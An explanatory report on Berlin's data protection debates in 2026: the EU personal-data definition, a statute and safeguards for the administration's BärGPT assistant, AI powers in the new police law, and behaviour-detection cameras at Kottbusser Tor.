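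Kamp responded on 28 January 2026, at the event that closed her year as chair of the Data Protection Conference. According to BlnBDI, she said the proposal went far beyond the Court's rulings and feared that much of online advertising could fall outside data protection law. The draft recital supports her on at least one point. The Court has held that when a company passes data to someone who can identify the person, the data are indirectly personal for the company too. Under the Commission's proposal, they would not have counted as personal data for the company. This difference matters particularly in online advertising, which depends on many companies passing on device and user IDs.

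Kamp proposed keeping the definition but relaxing some duties for companies that pseudonymise data well and whose processing has little effect on people. This would reward the kind of precaution the debt collector had taken half-heartedly, while keeping the data under supervision.

The member states have so far sided with the critics on the definition. After resistance from data protection authorities and civil society, the Cypriot presidency of the Council dropped the change in a draft of 20 February, according to CADE's *EU drops plan to revise definition of personal data in GDPR review*. Austria welcomed this, while Sweden wanted to keep discussing a new definition. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warned that a new recital could still encourage too broad an interpretation. On 21 October the governments agreed on their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in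 *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The narrower definition could still return, because the Council has yet to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, have tabled more than 1,000 amendments.

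The governments also want to make it easier to train AI on personal data, as Rudl (2026) explains in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The Data Protection Conference had asked for specific legal grounds for AI training, so its dispute with the legislators is mainly about the safeguards. The Commission's original proposal would let companies rely on legitimate interests for training and give people an unconditional right to object. If that becomes law, many more people will depend on whether an objection still counts after a company changes its plans.

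## AI in Berlin's administration and police

Public agencies need a statute that permits them to process personal data with AI. The GDPR does not let authorities rely on legitimate interests when carrying out their duties, although a company can try to use that ground to train AI on its customers' messages. In 2025 Kamp's authority helped the state government draft such a statute for AI in government offices. It had less success with the police. In December 2025 the Abgeordnetenhaus passed a police law that Kamp considers unconstitutional in part. Since October 2026 software has been analysing how people move at Kottbusser Tor, a busy roundabout in Kreuzberg with an open drug scene.

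### A statute for office AI

By 2024, Kamp's authority was taking part in a task force on AI set up by the Senate Chancellery, the governing mayor's office. In 2025, its work on the task force was mainly in a new subgroup on data protection, which dealt with the legal basis for AI systems and the safeguards agencies would need.

The legal basis was to be a new section 16a in Berlin's E-Government Act, the law on digital administration. Companies that rely on legitimate interests to process personal data must balance those interests against the rights of the people affected, and they often pass this test only if they take precautions. An agency acting under a statute does not carry out the test. The GDPR's general security duties still apply to it, but the authority wanted the statute to require the precautions that companies take to pass the test.

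The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection asked above all that processing personal data should not change the model. A language model can summarize a letter for an official without its parameters changing. If the operator used the letters for further training, details from one person's file could appear in an answer about someone else. Keeping the model fixed also prevents uncontrolled learning from introducing biases.

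The authority also wanted the statute to name the goals of data protection, such as confidentiality and transparency, so that agencies would know what their safeguards had to achieve. It asked for a clause requiring a later evaluation because AI and its risks change quickly.

The Chancellery adopted the main proposals but not all of them. The authority named only one rejected proposal, the evaluation clause, and regretted that it was left out. Agencies still have to review their risk assessments under the GDPR when the risks change, but without the clause nobody has to check whether section 16a itself has become outdated.

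At the end of 2025 the bill was before parliament. Kamp had helped to write the rule, and a companion amendment was to extend it to her own office, which the E-Government Act does not cover directly because the office is independent.

### BärGPT

The subgroup first applied these ideas to BärGPT, a text assistant for Berlin's public employees. The Chancellery developed it with CityLAB, an innovation lab that a Berlin technology foundation runs with the Chancellery's support. They started with workshops in which staff from several agencies identified uses for generative AI, according to Open Source Wettbewerb's *BärGPT* (2026), an entry in an open-source software competition. BärGPT drafts and edits texts, translates, summarises documents and searches files by meaning. Staff have also used it in recruitment to shorten selection procedures and write specialist questions.

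The underlying language model posed a legal problem even before anyone used it. Developers train such models on enormous collections of text, and an agency cannot trace which personal data these contained or whether the developer was allowed to use them. In the foreword to her 2024 report, Kamp asked how unlawful training affects the later use of a model. The European Data Protection Board gave a first answer at the end of 2024, in an opinion on which her authority had worked intensively. According to the Board, an organisation can, under certain conditions, lawfully use a model that its developer may have trained unlawfully.

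The authority applied this to the whole system around the model. Technical and organisational measures must adequately protect the people whose data the system handles, regardless of how the model was trained. An operator could, for example, filter personal details out of the answers. The authority also recommends building an assistant that does not depend on a particular model, so that Berlin could replace a model that turned out to be unacceptable.

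This position is pragmatic, but it lets developers who broke the law in training keep their public customers, and a filter in a Berlin office does little for the people whose data they took. A stricter position would have left the administration without a language model, because the authority could not rule out unlawful training for any model on the market.

The subgroup chose the safeguards by first identifying the risks that BärGPT's planned architecture and functions would foreseeably create. It then used the Standard Data Protection Model, a method of the German authorities that organises safeguards under seven goals. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are familiar from IT security. The others are transparency, data minimisation, unlinkability (nobody should combine data collected for different purposes) and intervenability (people must be able to have their data corrected or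 deleted). For each goal, the subgroup identified measures that seemed suitable to reduce the risks substantially.

The BärGPT trial began in November 2025, at first without personal data, which kept it outside the GDPR while the legal basis was missing. Before officials could enter personal data, parliament had to pass section 16a and the authority had to check whether BärGPT met the requirements. The restriction probably ruled out much of the daily work an office would want such a tool for, since most letters to an agency contain at least a name. In recruitment, staff could use BärGPT to write the questions but not enter the applications.

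Kamp's authority does not have the staff to work this closely on every project. It asks agencies to follow its standard procedure for digital projects first, then bring it any questions they cannot settle themselves. The agencies have to establish which institution processes which data and for what purpose, and assess the consequences in advance if the risk is likely to be high.

### The new police law

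The reform of Berlin's police law, the General Security and Order Act (ASOG), began as a bill of more than 700 pages from the governing parties, the CDU and the SPD. They involved Kamp's authority early on. But they later amended the bill on a tight schedule, and at the parliamentary hearing the authority could comment only on selected points of the amendment.

The authority objected to three new powers. Section 47a lets the police merge large parts of their databases on one platform and analyse them automatically. The authority holds that merging the data already uses it for a new purpose, and that the law should allow this only under defined conditions but sets none. The amendment improved the bill by letting the police merge data only to prepare an analysis, and include telephone and internet traffic data only where there is a concrete danger. But it also allowed self-learning systems,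 which the original bill had excluded because the constitutional requirements were unsettled.

The law requires the police to prevent discriminatory algorithms. The authority found this requirement too vague and recommended regular tests for bias, documentation of the training data and close, continuous monitoring.

Under section 28a, the police may compare a person's face or voice with publicly accessible material on the internet. Software has to process the faces or voices of many uninvolved people to find one person. Parliament extended the power, against the authority's advice, beyond people responsible for a danger to include their contacts and companions.

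The third power, in section 42d, allows the police to train AI on personal data they already hold. The authority considers this power unconstitutional even after the amendment. In 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state may put data from intrusive surveillance to a new use only if that use would justify collecting the data again by comparably intrusive means. According to the authority, section 42d does not take enough account of this requirement and does not define clearly enough what the police may train their systems to do.

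### Thirty cameras at Kottbusser Tor

The reform also allowed behaviour detection at places that the police classify as high-crime. The police chose the software in the summer (Schwarzbeck, 2026, *Verhaltensscanner am Kotti startet noch im Sommer*). Installation at Kottbusser Tor began on 23 August, amid criticism from neighbours, researchers and politicians (Schwarzbeck, 2026, *Harte Kritik an der KI-Überwachung*). After a test phase, the system went live on 28 October.

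The software draws a stick figure over each person in the picture and describes their posture and movement as vectors (lists of numbers). It compares these with patterns from its training data and also considers the rest of the image for context. If a scene seems likely enough to be relevant to the police, a monitor lights up in the control room and an officer decides whether to ignore the alert or send a patrol, according to *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* (Schwarzbeck, 2026).

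The software is currently meant to detect people lying on the ground and movements that suggest an assault. *Verdrängung der Schwächsten* (Baack and Schwarzbeck, 2026) compared this with the roughly 3,400 offences the police recorded there in 2025. Assaults accounted for 461, about 14 per cent. The software probably cannot recognise the 560 drug offences or the 1,068 cases of theft, robbery, burglary and receiving stolen goods.

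For Kottbusser Tor alone, the interior department puts the investment at 1,888,000 euros and the running costs at 349,000 euros a year. Over two years of operation, the total would be almost 2.6 million euros. The department planned to start at Warschauer Brücke by the end of 2026 and at Alexanderplatz and Görlitzer Park in 2027. Tests around the town hall, the department's own building and the Jewish Museum are due in the second quarter of 2027. Kurz (2026) reported in *Was Verhaltensscanner erkennen sollen* that the technical specification for such protected buildings provides for fixed and mobile cameras that scan everything moving nearby, and that the police could add drone footage.

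The department says it aims to identify dangerous situations automatically. A reasonable argument for this is that nobody can watch thirty live pictures attentively for a whole shift, and an alert may bring help sooner to someone who is being beaten or has collapsed. If officers looked only at flagged scenes, they would also watch fewer passers-by. According to *Welches Polizeigesetz braucht Berlin?* (2026), a summary of the parties' pre-election answers by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union, the CDU sees the reform as a way to modernise the police and wants them to use every option it allows, while the SPD wants to see how the law works before changing it.

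### Kamp's questions

Kamp's account of the police reform in her annual report does not mention behaviour detection. She discussed it on 22 September 2026, five weeks before the launch, in an interview with Kurz (2026) titled *„Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet“* ("The possibility of using public space anonymously is disappearing"). She declined to comment directly on the project because her office was examining it, and instead listed what matters in such systems generally.

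Among other things, she asked whether anonymisation or pseudonymisation works. The stick figures leave out faces, skin colour and tattoos, but the way a person moves can also identify them. When the police demonstrated the system with a staged fight, they saw the fighters in a clear picture, since an officer has to see what is happening before sending a patrol. The court's reason for treating the S-Bahn footage as personal data applies at least as well to police cameras.

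She also asked how a system classifies the scenes it detects, and which provision of police law covers them. In Mannheim, where the police have used similar technology since 2018, the software distinguishes 15 kinds of behaviour, including harmless ones such as hugging and dancing. Berlin has no such list. The interior department disclosed the two categories in its answer to a question from the Greens. The law does not specify them, so the police could probably add others without parliament's approval.

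Kamp also named recognition rates. The day after the opening ceremony, Schwarzbeck watched a man at the square push a woman, who tried to fend off his arm (*Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*, 2026). No police intervened. A bystander cannot tell whether the cameras missed the scuffle, the software rated it harmless, or an officer dismissed the alert. An evaluation that counted only the alerts would not reveal incidents that the software had missed. To find those, people would need to go through a sample of the footage.

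Kamp also raises the risk of discrimination, which is easiest to see in the second category, people lying on the ground. This is not an offence, and the police want to find people who have had an accident. But most people who lie down at Kottbusser Tor are homeless, so the software will repeatedly single them out. An alert can also have consequences when there is little evidence, because the square is a weapons ban zone, where the police may check people without any suspicion, and because people tend to trust software. The officer's decision is supposed to be the safeguard, but the law requires little of the officer before a search.

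The signs announcing the surveillance are slightly larger than a sheet of A4 paper. Four men drinking beer opposite the cameras had not noticed the signs. According to Schwarzbeck, nothing on the signs indicates that the footage might be used to train the software.

Kurz introduces Kamp as a critic of the project who is nevertheless sceptical about mandatory checks by her own authority, probably because she cannot order the police to stop what she finds unlawful. Mandatory checks would also take up staff time, and politicians could cite them as proof that the system is under control.

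Surveillance can also displace people, an effect that data protection law does not cover. A study for the Senate's health department found that repressive measures against the drug scene mainly move it elsewhere. In March 2026 the interior department acknowledged that people of interest to the police were already avoiding the surveillance at Kottbusser Tor by moving into side streets.

### After the election

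In late August 2026, before the election, the Left and the Greens asked Berlin's constitutional court to review the police law (Mies, 2026, *Normenkontrollklage gegen Polizeigesetz*). In this procedure, the court examines the provisions themselves, so nobody affected has to sue first. According to *Linke und Grüne ziehen vor den Verfassungsgerichtshof* (Glismann, 2026), the application covers AI video surveillance, biometric matching, AI training on police data, automated data analysis and spyware. Kamp's authority had objected to three of these powers.

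The Left then won the most votes on 20 September. It had promised to cut back video surveillance and abolish the special classification of high-crime places, on which the cameras legally depend. But it needs partners, including the SPD, which helped introduce the system.

The Left, the Greens and the SPD concluded their exploratory talks on 17 October with the paper *Mehr gemeinsam, mehr Berlin* (2026). They agreed to evaluate video surveillance in 2028 and to involve the police in the evaluation. Schwarzbeck took this as a sign that they expected the cameras to still be running then. Negotiators told him that they had not yet discussed the AI cameras specifically. The Left wanted to remove those cameras and the Greens had not committed themselves, while he expected the SPD to defend them.

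On 3 December, civil rights groups including Amnesty and the hacker association Chaos Computer Club urged the coalition negotiators to end behaviour detection, automated data analysis and checks without suspicion. The groups also asked them to expand freedom of information again, after the restrictions that Kamp had opposed in the spring, according to Reuter (2026) in *CCC, Amnesty und Co. fordern Kurswechsel in Berlins Sicherheitspolitik*. The digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft published the appeal the same day as *Offener Brief zur Berliner Koalitionsverhandlung* (2026).

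A day later, the talks were in their final stage and warnings of a budget emergency had led all three parties to lower expectations, Rada (2026) reported in *Koalitionsverhandlungen in Berlin*. The lack of money may threaten the planned sites more than Kottbusser Tor, where the state has already paid for the cameras and would save only the running costs by switching them off. If the coalition keeps the police law as it is, the Left and the Greens will govern under provisions they have asked the constitutional court to strike down.
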